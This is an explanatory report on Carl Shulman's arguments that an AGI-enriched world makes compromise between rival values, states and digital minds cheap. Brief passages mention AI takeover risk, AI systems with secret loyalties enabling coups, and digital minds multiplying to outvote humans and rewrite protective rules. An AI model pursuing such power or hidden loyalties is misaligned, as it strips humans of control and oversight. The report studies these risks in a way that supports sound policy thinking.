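# Carl Shulman on compromise between competing values after AGI

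## Who Carl Shulman is and what future he expects after AGI

Carl Shulman is an independent researcher who studies how advanced AI could affect economies, governments and the balance of power between states. He studied philosophy at the University of Toronto and Harvard, then law at New York University, and he writes the blog *Reflective Disequilibrium*. He keeps a low profile and has influenced people more through conversation than through his writing. In the 2023 podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, said that many earlier guests traced a lot of their biggest ideas to Shulman. At the time, Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

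Much of Shulman's work starts from the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work humans can. He argues that AGI could make the world so rich that rival nations, and people with rival ideologies and moral views, could each get most of what they want. It could also let whoever has it first take nearly everything. No party can be sure of getting it first, and he expects each to dread ending up helpless more than it would enjoy ruling the others. So he wants them to agree, while the outcome is still uncertain, to share the gains instead of fighting to win them all.

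He has never published this as a single theory. Patel's first interview covers how AI could speed up its own development, and the second, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, covers AI takeover and the far future. Rob Wiblin interviewed him at greater length in 2024 for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Most of the economics is in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, and the second part covers government and politics. Two papers with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Sharing the world with digital minds* and *Propositions concerning digital minds and society*, discuss what we might owe to thinking machines. An earlier paper with Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong, *Racing to the precipice*, models a race between AI developers who can gain speed by skimping on safety. The interviews date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show what Shulman thinks of AI systems released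 since.

Shulman tends to put numbers on things early. In his work on global catastrophes, he went through the scientific fields and the industries in US economic statistics one by one, listed everything anyone had proposed as a threat to civilisation, and checked each candidate. He told Patel that the case for most of them, such as the dying honeybees, turned out to be weak. The case was stronger for nuclear war, biological weapons and AI. His forecast for the world after AGI similarly relies on rough arithmetic from prices and physical limits. He has also invested in the wider AI industry based on this forecast, but he avoids investing in the AI labs because of potential conflicts of interest.

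Shulman talks mostly of pluralism, deals and gains from trade, but a few more exact terms are useful. *Value pluralism* here means the political aim that the future should reflect many people's values rather than one group's. For example, a country could require opposition votes before anyone changes the goals of its most powerful AI systems. (Moral philosophers use the same phrase for the thesis that there are several basic goods.) A *compromise* gives each party a share of resources or influence instead of having them compete for all of it, as when two states that both want the Moon's minerals divide its surface. *Moral trade* is an exchange between parties with different moral views that each party thinks makes the world better. If one person cares most about farm animals and another about poverty, the second can give up meat in return for the first donating to a poverty charity, and both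 will think the world has improved. A *winner-take-all outcome* is a future in which one state, company, faction or AI system decides what happens to nearly all resources. This could happen if one country's robots reached every asteroid first and kept everyone else away.

### Cheap minds and machines that copy themselves

Compromise is easier when there is a great deal to share. Shulman expects that there will be, first because he foresees an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI does the research that improves AI. To judge whether one would happen, he compares how fast research gets harder with how fast results come in. Over one period that economists have studied, the computing power a dollar could buy rose about a million-fold, while the labour behind that progress grew 18-fold. Computing power per dollar therefore doubled about twenty times while labour doubled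 a little over four times, which is four or five doublings of computing power for each doubling of labour.

When people do the research, the rising difficulty only means that progress takes more and more work. If AI does it, doubling the computing power roughly doubles the number of researchers. Part of each doubling offsets the rising difficulty, and the rest makes the next doubling come sooner. Shulman told Patel that the ratio had probably fallen as chips neared physical limits, and that any input that failed to grow with the others would eventually slow the loop. He expects software to lead, because a better program can run immediately on every existing chip.

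Shulman estimates how much work such AI could do by comparing it with the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Evolution produced skilled thinking at that power, so he supposes that mature computers will match it. Wiblin put the cost of electricity for an hour of an expert's labour at less than one cent, not including the cost of the chips.

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that humanity uses energy at a rate of about 10 trillion watts, while sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 200,000 trillion watts. Capturing 5 or 10 per cent of that sunlight would give each person roughly a million watts. That could power either 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI labour at 20 watts each or 10,000 human-sized robots at 100 watts each, the power a whole human body uses. An AI working all 8,760 hours of the year at $100 an hour, a wage that millions of Americans exceed, would do close to $900,000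 worth of work. Fifty thousand of them would do about $44 billion worth, which Shulman rounds up to "more than $50 billion" for every person on Earth.

That dollar figure is what so much labour would cost at today's wages. Shulman points out that the price of a lawyer's or a doctor's time would collapse relative to the price of a piece of toast. The figure therefore measures how much thinking would be available, but is a poor guide to how many houses or meals there would be.

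For those, the machines have to spread into the physical world. Today an extra factory is worth less without people to staff it, and human populations grow slowly. Robots controlled by capable AI would remove that limit, because the economy could produce its own workers as well as its tools. Growth would then depend on how long the whole system of robots and factories takes to build a copy of itself.

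Shulman's fastest examples of doubling come from biology, where cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days. These show that fast copying is physically possible, but they are not estimates for a chip plant. The prices he cites are more relevant. In 2024 an Nvidia H100, an AI chip that he thinks is close to the brain in raw calculation though not in memory, cost about $30,000, or 300 hours of work at $100 an hour. An industrial robot cost $50,000 to $100,000 and, with good enough software, might replace several factory workers. The best solar panels in sunny places returned the energy that went into them in about two-thirds of a year. Shulman supposes another tenfold improvement or so, which would let the energy supply double in about a month. Wiblin summarized Shulman's picture as an economy that doubles every couple of months, compared with roughly every 15 years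 today.

The step from eight months to one is the weakest in the argument. It requires nearly all of the supposed tenfold gain, and Shulman concedes that building quickly works against that gain, because the energy used to build a new factory is then spread over fewer panels. Wiblin worried instead that large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly than simple ones. Shulman answered that the need for food and schooling slows them down. Farm chickens with unlimited feed grow enormous in six weeks, and a machine mind needs to learn its trade only once because every copy retains what it learned.

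Copying continues until some resource runs out. On Earth, the limit might be metals, room for solar panels, or the planet's capacity to shed heat, since enough power stations would eventually boil the oceans. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times Earth's solar energy and heat capacity, so he multiplies his figures by as much as a billion, to 50 trillion brain-equivalents per human. At that scale, even today's rates of redistribution would make everyone rich.

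These are all forecasts. When Wiblin asked in 2024 how likely such a transition was to happen, or clearly begin, within 20 years, Shulman said "more likely than not". He also considered an AI takeover a serious risk, though less likely than a future in which human institutions approve the path taken.

### What the economists object

Shulman's impression in 2024 was that the vast majority of economists thought even 30 per cent annual growth extremely improbable. He borrows that threshold for "explosive" growth from the researcher Tom Davidson, and it is far below his own forecast. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year doubles in about 2.6 years, so machines that took two years to copy themselves could still produce faster growth than that.

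The main objection, named after the economist William Baumol, is that if AI speeds up most tasks but cannot speed up some, the slow ones will hold back total output. When some sectors become much more productive, their goods get cheaper and their share of spending shrinks, so the sectors that have not improved come to dominate the economy. Farming, for example, was once most of the economy and is now a small part of it.

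Shulman's first answer is that many versions of this objection assume weaker AI than the question supposes. Some people object that firms will still need managers or marketing, but people learn to manage and to market, and AGI by definition can learn what people learn. He told 80,000 Hours about capable economists who had unknowingly assumed AI that failed at many jobs, and some of them later changed their minds. I think this is a good answer to a confused objection, but it depends entirely on the definition of AGI and gives no reason to think that such AI will arrive.

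In his second answer, he grants that a slow sector exists and asks how much it could hold back growth. If it starts at 1 per cent of the economy, then by the time it reaches 99 per cent, everything else has grown a thousandfold or more, and people are consuming perhaps a hundred times what they did. His precedent is farming, whose shrinking share of the economy did not stop incomes from multiplying after the Industrial Revolution. He also cites *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that put numbers on the common objections and found it hard to choose values that rule out explosive growth. For the slow sector to block growth completely, people would have to care about little except such things as time with the original *Mona Lisa*.

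This argument is about how rich the world gets, and Shulman concedes more about how fast it gets there. Some processes, such as pregnancy, take a fixed amount of time however much money is spent, and some experiments may too. He had found no example that would stop fast growth, and he invited people to propose one. He also allows that someone could argue for machines that take two or four years to double. At four years, annual growth would be about 19 per cent, and the sceptics would be right on the 30 per cent test. That would hardly matter for compromise, because a world that became a thousand times richer over decades would have just as much to share.

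Shulman's forecast depends on AI that can do all human work, including physical work. As of late 2026 no such AI exists, and AI has not made any economy grow at close to 30 per cent a year. Ordinary growth figures therefore do not refute the forecast. Rapid progress in AI also does not settle whether bottlenecks would limit growth.

### Why a short lead could decide everything

The danger depends heavily on how fast industry grows. At Shulman's fastest pace, the stock of machines doubles twelve times in a year, a 4,096-fold increase, so a country one year ahead could have thousands of times its rival's industrial capacity. If doubling took two years, the same lead would give it only 1.4 times its rival's capacity. Shulman doubts that nuclear deterrence would survive the larger gap. The leader could field tens of thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile, and swarms of tiny drones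 to find and sabotage weapons before launch. A rival a year or two behind might lose its armed forces without being able to inflict serious losses in return.

The leading country might not need to attack anyone. Most of the sunlight that reaches Earth's surface falls outside the territory of any state, much of it on the oceans, and no state owns the asteroids. It could fill these places with its machines while others were still catching up. Technological leads usually fade, but Shulman points out that this one could leave a permanent gap in natural resources, which by then would be the basis of industrial and military power.

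A similar seizure could happen inside a country. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and taxpayers, which has restrained them somewhat. Automated forces would obey whomever their makers programmed them to obey. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that AI could go from being marginal to military power to nearly all of that power depending on AI and robots, and that this "could happen within one election cycle". He compared this to a British prime minister who took office in 1800 and was still in power today because the next election had not yet been held. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) later examined this danger in detail, including AI systems with secret loyalties and small groups with exclusive access to the strongest systems.

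Shulman would gladly trade some speed for safety, and he suggests that an economy that doubled every year instead of every month would be fast enough. But each side can cite the other's pace as a reason not to slow down. In 2024 he did not favour voluntary pauses by AI companies. He told 80,000 Hours that a pause would do far more good later, when AI was close to automating its own improvement and the evidence of danger was plain, and that companies that paused early might be unable to do so again. He thinks agreements between rivals, by contrast, need an early start because they take years to prepare. If the prospect of total dominance becomes obvious only late, he expects "a mad scramble for it".

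## Why a very rich future makes it cheap to satisfy competing values

Shulman's case for sharing starts from his forecast of thousandfold or greater growth. Many of the things people want cost a roughly fixed amount, so they take up a shrinking share of total wealth as it grows. People who want different things can also take different parts of that wealth. A party that shares therefore gives up little that it values, whereas it risks ending up with nothing if it fights for everything. Tomasik had already argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) that rivals with different values may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting to take everything. In his interviews, Shulman adds an estimate of how much there would be to share.

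### How far a small share would go

Shulman told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he was not very worried about people being unable to earn a living if machines do all the work, because governments already redistribute a good part of what their countries produce, and in some places they spend about half of it. If output rose a hundredfold or a thousandfold and governments kept redistributing at existing rates, he said, people would on average be hundreds of times richer. That estimate assumes high figures for both growth and the share redistributed. Half of a thousandfold increase, shared equally, is 500 times today's average income, but a fifth of a hundredfold increase is only 20 times.

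Wiblin suggested that redistributing 1 per cent of global GDP fairly evenly might be enough for everyone to live in luxury. Whether it would be enough depends partly on how much output grows. If output rose a hundredfold, 1 per cent of it would equal everything the world produces now, and an equal share would be today's average income. After a thousandfold rise, each share would be ten times as large.

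Shulman expects democracies to redistribute a larger share of output than they do today. High taxes on wages and investment now discourage work and saving, which leaves less to redistribute. Once natural resources limit further industrial growth, a government could auction the right to use them. The payments would discourage very little, because resources such as sunlight exist whether or not anyone is paid to produce them. In his example, a typical person could earn $500,000 a year in wages or receive $100 million a year from land and resource revenue. He thinks the vote would "not be a close call", since the second amount is 200 times the first.

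Some countries have far more natural resources per person than others. Singapore has about 8,000 people per square kilometre, while Canada and Australia have two or three. Shulman says states could still share the resources that nobody owns yet fairly evenly. If the planet's capacity to shed heat limited industry, for instance, they could divide heat quotas by population, past economic contribution, or a mix of the two. They could also give each country a share of space. But they would have to agree on a rule before anyone took these resources.

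### What anyone would want with a distant galaxy

How much a share is worth depends on what its owner wants. A small part of a vast future could almost fully satisfy *satiable values*, such as wanting a long and comfortable life. Under *linear values*, twice the resources are always twice as good. Someone who wants as many happy beings as possible to exist has linear values, because each extra galaxy could hold as many of them as the last.

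Shulman argues that satisfying people's self-interest would take very little of the universe. Some galaxies are so far away that the expansion of the universe would prevent anyone who reached one from ever returning to Earth. Owning such a galaxy would not make a person's life at home more comfortable, but it could serve other aims, such as beauty, the protection of nature, having many descendants, or making the world better from an impartial point of view.

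He describes most of these as weak preferences that have little effect on everyday life. People give a much smaller share of their income to charity than they vote to pay in tax, so he expects politics may settle the use of distant resources more than private spending does. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a reason why people might prefer this. Suppose each of 1,000 people values a dollar spent on a shared moral aim as much as one cent spent on themselves. Anyone who gives a dollar alone loses 99 cents' worth of value. If all of them give a dollar, each gets $10 worth of value in return.

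Self-interest may not be satisfied as quickly as Shulman supposes. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that selfish wants can be linear too. A person might want thousands of blissful copies of themselves, galaxies to collect, or more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. They also estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion in total, which at a 5 per cent return would bring in $800 billion a year, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. This suggests that people don't become generous just because they have more than they need, though it is only weak evidence about what people would do with galaxies, since a billionaire today still has plenty of selfish uses for money.

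Shulman's argument also depends on people continuing to want different things. In 2023 he told Patel that if human institutions stay in charge, some differences in people's tastes will probably last, instead of everyone settling on one best way to fill all the available space. He added that the variety might be only local, with people agreeing to fill distant regions with one thing, perhaps very happy beings. He called this "very out on a limb speculation".

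Shulman's most concrete example of lasting variety is population. Some societies might divide their resources among many descendants, while others might choose to have fewer people with more resources each, and they could "just coexist". This works only as long as each side tolerates what the other does at home. Someone might demand continuous redistribution across the whole world, which would require every society to help support the others' populations. Someone else might object to creating new people anywhere if it lowered the average income, even if the new people would live far better than we do. Shulman leaves such disputes to negotiation and to institutions like democracy and national sovereignty. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that writers on the far future, including Shulman and Bostrom, give institutions too little attention. That criticism applies less to these interviews,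 in which Shulman relies heavily on institutions.

Variety could also end by accident. Shulman gives the example of a democracy with a one-in-fifty chance at each election of turning into a dictatorship, whose ruler then programs AI police to keep the regime in place forever. Such a democracy would have about a 2 per cent chance of surviving 200 elections. The permanent dictatorship is an example of *lock-in*, a state in which some values or institutions become so hard to change that they last indefinitely. For variety to last a very long time, a society has to make such states impossible to enter.

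### Splitting or fighting

The following example, including its numbers, is this report's and not Shulman's. It shows how satiable and linear values affect the choice between sharing and fighting. Two equally strong rivals can either split all resources evenly or fight, with the winner taking everything. Suppose first that both have satiable values, and that a fraction *x* of all resources is worth *x*/(*x* + 0.01) to each of them. One per cent of the resources is then worth 0.5, half is worth 0.98, and the whole is worth 0.99. Fighting gives each rival an even chance of 0.99 or nothing, which averages 0.495, so splitting is almost twice as good.

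If both sides have linear values, half of the resources is worth 0.5 to each, and so is an even chance of getting everything. Neither has a reason to prefer the split unless fighting does damage. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the fight ruins both, fighting is worth only 0.45 to each, and the difference of 0.05 is their only reason to split.

The rivals may not be equally strong. A rival with chance *p* of winning will accept any share that is worth at least as much to it as fighting. The smallest such share is 0.01*p*/(1.01 − *p*) with these satiable values and *p* with linear values.

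| Chance of winning | Smallest acceptable share, satiable values | Smallest acceptable share, linear values |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 90% | 8% | 90% |
| 99% | 50% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 99.9% |

A rival with a 90 per cent chance of winning would settle for 8 per cent of everything if its values were satiable, though it might well hold out for more. If its values were linear, it would demand 90 per cent. If the fight also carried the 10 per cent risk of ruin, these figures would fall to 4 and 81 per cent respectively. The demands rise steeply as victory becomes certain, which is one reason to make the deal early, while each side still has a real chance of losing.

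Greater wealth lowers the acceptable share only for satiable rivals. If the total grew 10,000-fold and their needs stayed the same, the 0.01 in the formula would shrink to a millionth. Even a satiable rival with a 99.9 per cent chance of winning would then accept 0.1 per cent of the total, while a linear rival with the same chance would still demand 99.9 per cent.

Compromise is difficult mainly when both sides have linear values. Suppose instead that the stronger side has linear values and a 90 per cent chance of winning, while the weaker side's values are satiable. The stronger side loses nothing in expectation by accepting 90 per cent of the resources. The weaker side gets the other 10 per cent, which is worth 0.91 to it, compared with an expected 0.1 from fighting.

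### Trading across moral disagreements

Rivals can do better than an even split if each gives up what it cares about less. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) worked out the theory of such trades between people whose moral views differ. In his example, Paul becomes a vegetarian and, in return, Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty.

Trade is possible even when two people want opposite things. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. An onlooker points out that their gifts will cancel each other out, so they both give the money to the charity Oxfam instead. The deal can work even if each believes their own side's campaign uses money twice as well as the other's. Each then values the two opposing gifts as much as an unopposed $500 gift to their own side. The alternative is $2,000 for Oxfam, so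 they should both accept if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

Some things are hard to divide. Ord imagines two people who would achieve more by working together on one project, though each would rather work alone than join the other's project. They can take turns if the opportunity recurs every week, or toss a coin if it comes only once, and both may prefer the coin toss to working apart. A lottery could also help rivals with linear values. Agreeing to a lottery for everything is worth as much to them as a fight with the same odds, and it avoids the fight's risk of ruin.

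Moral trade is nevertheless rare. In 2012, a website called Repledge planned to match donations to the two main US parties and send the money to charity instead, but it went offline before any trades took place, probably because of unresolved legal questions. Ord thinks the greatest obstacle is trust. Victoria can ask Paul whether he is still a vegetarian, but she also has to believe that he would not have given up meat without the deal. Contracts don't help with that, and the longer the deal runs, the harder it becomes even for Paul to know whether he would have.

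Payment can also encourage bad behaviour. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start eating it in the hope that others will pay them to stop. Ord doubts that this could make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop offering to pay if they saw that it did. This argument is weaker when someone threatens to do harm whether or not anyone has offered to pay.

### Threats and values that never have enough

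Forethought's essay examines whether trade could lead to a "mostly-great" future, one that achieves most of the value it could have had. It argues that only a narrow range of futures would qualify, and that most people probably won't come to agree on which ones. It presents trade between people who still disagree as the likeliest route. For example, people with ordinary moral views might make the Milky Way into their kind of utopia, while total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, might take all the other reachable galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, even if one was much smaller.

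Groups can also trade when one is more patient or more willing to take risks than the other. Sometimes the same resources can serve two views. If one group values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, they could create beings who have plenty of both.

Trade helps much less when the leading views are linear and each implies a different, specific best use of resources. Neither side is then likely to find a compromise much better than spending its own share as it chooses. Similar views can be harder to reconcile than different ones. In the essay's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but serve different gods, so neither has much to offer the other. Either of them could make a better bargain with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

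People can use threats to exploit what others care about. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. The people with the best values may also be the least willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody carries out a threat.

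How much damage threats would do depends on how goods and bads add up. On some views, value has a ceiling and a little suffering merely subtracts from a much larger good. A mostly-great future then seems likely even if people sometimes carry out their threats. On other views, bads weigh far more than goods, or no amount of good can make up for them. Even a small fraction of resources used to carry out threats could then spoil most of the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they have not studied threats closely, and that there is little public writing on them, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely. If people could reliably prevent threats, trade would fail to produce a mostly-great future only on the linear views.

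This supports Shulman's argument for satiable values, and Forethought likewise recommends giving a small share to views that are easy to satisfy. The essay also offers a reason to bargain before everyone is rich. Suppose a person wants comfort first and then as many galaxies as possible. While they are still poor, they may give up most of their claim to the galaxies for a guarantee of comfort. Once they are rich, they will want only galaxies. How people decide also matters, because a majority could ban something that it barely minds but a minority values highly.

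### Whether the powerful would share

This assumes that those in power have some reason to bargain. Shulman is far less confident about dictatorships than about democracies. He compares Norway and Alaska, which share their oil money fairly widely, with countries where a small elite steals most of it. Once a dictator no longer needs soldiers or taxpayers, people's safety from murder and torture would depend largely on the dictator's intentions and on pressure from abroad. He suggests that other countries could at least negotiate for people's right to leave, since even a cruel regime might lose very little by granting it.

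The computer scientist David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper *Gradual disempowerment*, sees a similar danger for democracies. The paper describes how people could lose control even if AI systems do what their owners want. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years because the states needed them and because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. When citizens no longer work or fight, a state gains little by educating them or letting them vote. If they all live on a basic income, the main way to get richer will be to campaign for a larger one, and governments may want to shut out citizens who do nothing but make demands.

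This undercuts Shulman's confidence that voters would choose the $100 million. They may well want it, but on Duvenaud's account the power of their votes has depended partly on their work. Owning property may not be enough protection either. English aristocrats had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they mostly missed out on the wealth it created.

Duvenaud thinks people might live well for a long time before the machine economy runs short of some basic resource. Keeping a family on an acre of land could then look "criminally decadent", if the same energy could support millions of digital minds that seemed more deserving. Wiblin replied with Shulman's abundance argument, that the Earth is so small compared with the rest of the universe that leaving even half of its surface to humans would use almost none of the available resources. Duvenaud asked who would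 be making the deal. He compared people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government could decide to protect the forest. Without one, the city expands a plot at a time, and whoever lives next to the last trees has a strong reason to cut them down, even if there is plenty of land elsewhere.

Duvenaud concedes that he has no decisive argument that people would lose even a small permanent income. He also agrees with Wiblin that advanced AI may eventually make binding agreements much easier. But he worries that people may lose their influence before those agreements are possible, and that others would then settle the terms without them.

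## How humans and digital minds could share resources

Compromise is harder when one side could make much better use of the resources than the other. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider this case in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. A *digital mind* is a mind that runs on computers and may have interests that matter morally. Some digital minds could be *super-beneficiaries*, which turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. If well-being is what matters, they would have a stronger claim than humans to almost all resources.

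The idea goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a "utility monster" as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains more well-being from any sacrifice than its victims lose, so utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom use the less pejorative term "super-beneficiary" and argue that such beings could really exist.

They assume that a suitably built computer could be conscious. The AI company Anthropic treats the question as open, and says in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models that it is unsure whether Claude's interests matter morally. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, replied in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that AIs are not conscious, and that training them to think they might be could make them impossible to control.

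### Minds that get more from less

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. The simplest is copying. A human pregnancy takes nine months and produces a baby, whereas a computer can copy an adult mind as soon as someone supplies the hardware. Digital minds may also be cheap to maintain, since they need no food, housing or medicine. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

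Computer chips work millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years in one calendar year. Running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, so speeding up a mind yields about as much life per chip as copying it. But speed lets an existing mind buy more years of experience, which matters to people who care more about helping existing minds than about creating new ones.

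Digital minds might also feel more pleasure than humans. Boredom and tolerance reduce most human pleasures over time. Evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal affects those chances nearly as much. Engineers would not have to copy either limit in digital minds. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, they could build minds with desires that are easy to satisfy, such as a desire for at least fourteen stars to exist.

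David Mathers questions several of these routes in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*. He argues that fast copying could make digital minds numerous, and so increase their total well-being, but would not show that they get more well-being than humans from the same resources. He is right, so the claim about efficiency has to rest on the other routes. Mathers also finds little evidence in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" that digital minds would need fewer resources to maintain, and doubts that one conscious mind can feel more intense pleasure than another. The number of digital minds still matters for sharing, because votes and equal payments go to every mind, however efficiently it turns resources into well-being.

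Experts do not expect extreme super-beneficiaries, meaning digital minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, to account for much of digital minds' welfare at first. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people with relevant expertise what share of that welfare would come from such minds ten years after the first digital mind. The median answer was 7.5 per cent, the mean was 23.1 per cent, and the most common answer was zero. These figures are expected shares of welfare, not the probability that such minds will exist. Doubters thought such minds would be hard to build and would have little commercial use. Others argued that even a few of them could account for most of the total welfare.

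The survey question leaves out much of what concerns Shulman and Bostrom, because on their definition a mind with ordinary feelings can be a super-beneficiary if it needs few enough resources to run. The experts' median estimate was that digital minds could together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind's creation. Both questions assumed that this first mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who think digital minds are likely or important.

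### A ten-thousandth for humans

If super-beneficiaries already exist, each unit of resources moved from humans to them raises total well-being. The gain need not shrink as they get richer, because they can spend the extra resources on more copies of themselves. Following a simple utilitarian rule would therefore mean giving them everything and letting humanity die out once people are no longer useful.

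People could avoid the problem by never creating such minds. If morality requires us to make people happy but not to create more happy people, nobody has a duty to create them. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of this view also gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Mathers replies that someone can think it morally neutral to create happy people without accepting the strict version. On other views, a future without super-beneficiaries would be a terrible waste.

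Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. To a total utilitarian, the mixed option is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be at least 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything.

They give four reasons to make the mixed option more likely and both extremes less likely. People may be wrong about what matters morally, and the mixed option does well on either view. It also reflects people's different moral views. In terms of game theory, each side can expect more from it than from an even chance of getting everything or nothing. Finally, a plan that offers something to everyone should attract more political support.

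Mathers objects that the 90 per cent figure comes with very little argument. Shulman's estimate of the solar system's energy, which he gave to 80,000 Hours in 2024, makes it more plausible. If 8 billion people shared 0.01 per cent of that energy, each would have about half as much power as all of humanity uses now. This should be plenty for people with satiable values. For people with linear values, however, the mixed option would be almost a total defeat, because 0.01 per cent of the resources is worth only 0.01 per cent of the best outcome.

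The size of the human share is also open to negotiation. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a list of tentative claims, suggests three possible minimums, each harder to defend than the one before: a fantastically good life for everyone, a quadrillionth of the accessible universe for each person, or human control of perhaps 10 per cent of all resources. For 8 billion people, a quadrillionth each comes to 0.0008 per cent, about a twelfth of the human share in the earlier paper. Ten per cent would be a thousand times the earlier share.

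In *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, Zack M. Davis accepts the logic of the mixed option and extends it to AIs whose goals seem worthless to us. An AI that wanted only paperclips would also lose almost nothing by leaving humans 0.01 per cent of the resources. But Davis sees no way for humans to make such a deal and know they had made it.

### Why equal shares would fail

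Shulman argues that a government would run into problems if it taxed natural resources and paid the same basic income to every human and every digital mind, even though equal shares might seem fairer. He described these problems to Patel in 2023 and to 80,000 Hours in 2024.

A digital mind that needs very little can spend the rest of its payment on making copies of itself, each of which receives the same payment and can make more copies. The minds that copy themselves most become a growing share of the population, and everyone's payment falls as the number of recipients rises. Copying remains affordable until the payment only just covers the cost of running one more of the cheapest minds that qualify, long after the payment has become too small to keep a human alive.

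Suppose the fund starts by paying 10 billion people $100 million each a year, the figure Shulman used for income from land and resources. Suppose also, using invented living costs, that a human can survive on $10,000 a year and a digital mind on $1. Once the fund has more than 100 trillion recipients, each payment is too small for a human to live on. A trillion digital minds that doubled every month would pass that number in seven months. They could keep copying themselves until there were about a billion billion of them. Wages would not keep people alive either, because the same growth could push pay down to what a machine needs to survive.

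Mathers argues that fairness does not require equal payments. Many countries pay extra benefits to disabled people because they have greater needs, and few people call this unfair discrimination. In the example, paying every human $10,000 first would take only 0.01 per cent of the fund. This is a good reason to think humans could fairly receive more than digital minds. But if digital minds can multiply without limit, the fund will eventually be too small to meet everyone's needs. The government would then have to put humans first even though the same money could keep many more digital minds alive.

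Shulman suggests two ways to protect humans. A government could give the existing human population an endowment or pension that no later government could tax away. Or individuals and countries could each keep their own resources, so that anyone who made many copies would have to divide their own wealth among them. The copies could still end up very poor under these rules, so he also suggests legally requiring anyone who creates a mind to give it a minimum amount of resources. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that creators could post a bond to cover the new mind's needs, or that governments could issue a limited number of permits.

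Such rules restrict the freedom to reproduce, so Shulman and Bostrom ask whether we would accept them for ourselves. Suppose people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. A few enthusiasts could have so many children that they could not support them, and bankrupt the welfare system. Societies would probably limit how many children people could make this way. If those limits would be acceptable, similar limits on reproduction by digital minds need not discriminate against machines.

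Shulman expects people to choose an arrangement like this because AI advisers would warn them about the consequences of an equal basic income. The protection would then have to last. If digital minds ran a million times faster than humans, they would experience a million years in each calendar year, and could use that time to change the rules.

### Votes and consent by design

Copying could also let digital minds become an overwhelming majority of voters and change the taxes and property rights that protect humans. Someone rich enough could mass-produce voters who supported any cause. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that societies would have to either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. For example, a person who made 999 copies of themselves might have to share one vote with them, so that each had a thousandth.

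They also suggest that illegally made copies could be given less political power than similar minds, to reduce the incentive to make them. This would penalise a mind for what its maker did, and it seems to conflict with their principle that how a being came into existence should not affect its moral status. They reply that beings with equal moral status need not always have equal legal rights, and that practical dangers can sometimes justify a difference.

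Even full rights might do a digital mind little good. Shulman gave 80,000 Hours the example of an AI that owns itself, receives government payments and can vote. If the company that made it has programmed it to send back every dollar and vote however the company prefers, its rights are "empty shells" that also make the company richer and more powerful.

Bostrom and Shulman think that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it, but that consent alone is not enough protection. A maker can design a mind to agree to almost anything, and employers would want unusually compliant workers, so one such mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. Bostrom and Shulman also advise against making minds that will probably lead miserable lives, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

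The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines an AI on a probe that descends into the Sun and is glad to die for its scientific mission. Schwitzgebel has mixed feelings about this, but thinks a being with human-like intelligence should want to survive and have a certain dignity. Shulman suspects this view is too closely tied to human evolution. People value status and survival for biological reasons, and other minds might reasonably care less about them. Death might also matter less to a mind whose backup preserved everything except its last few moments.

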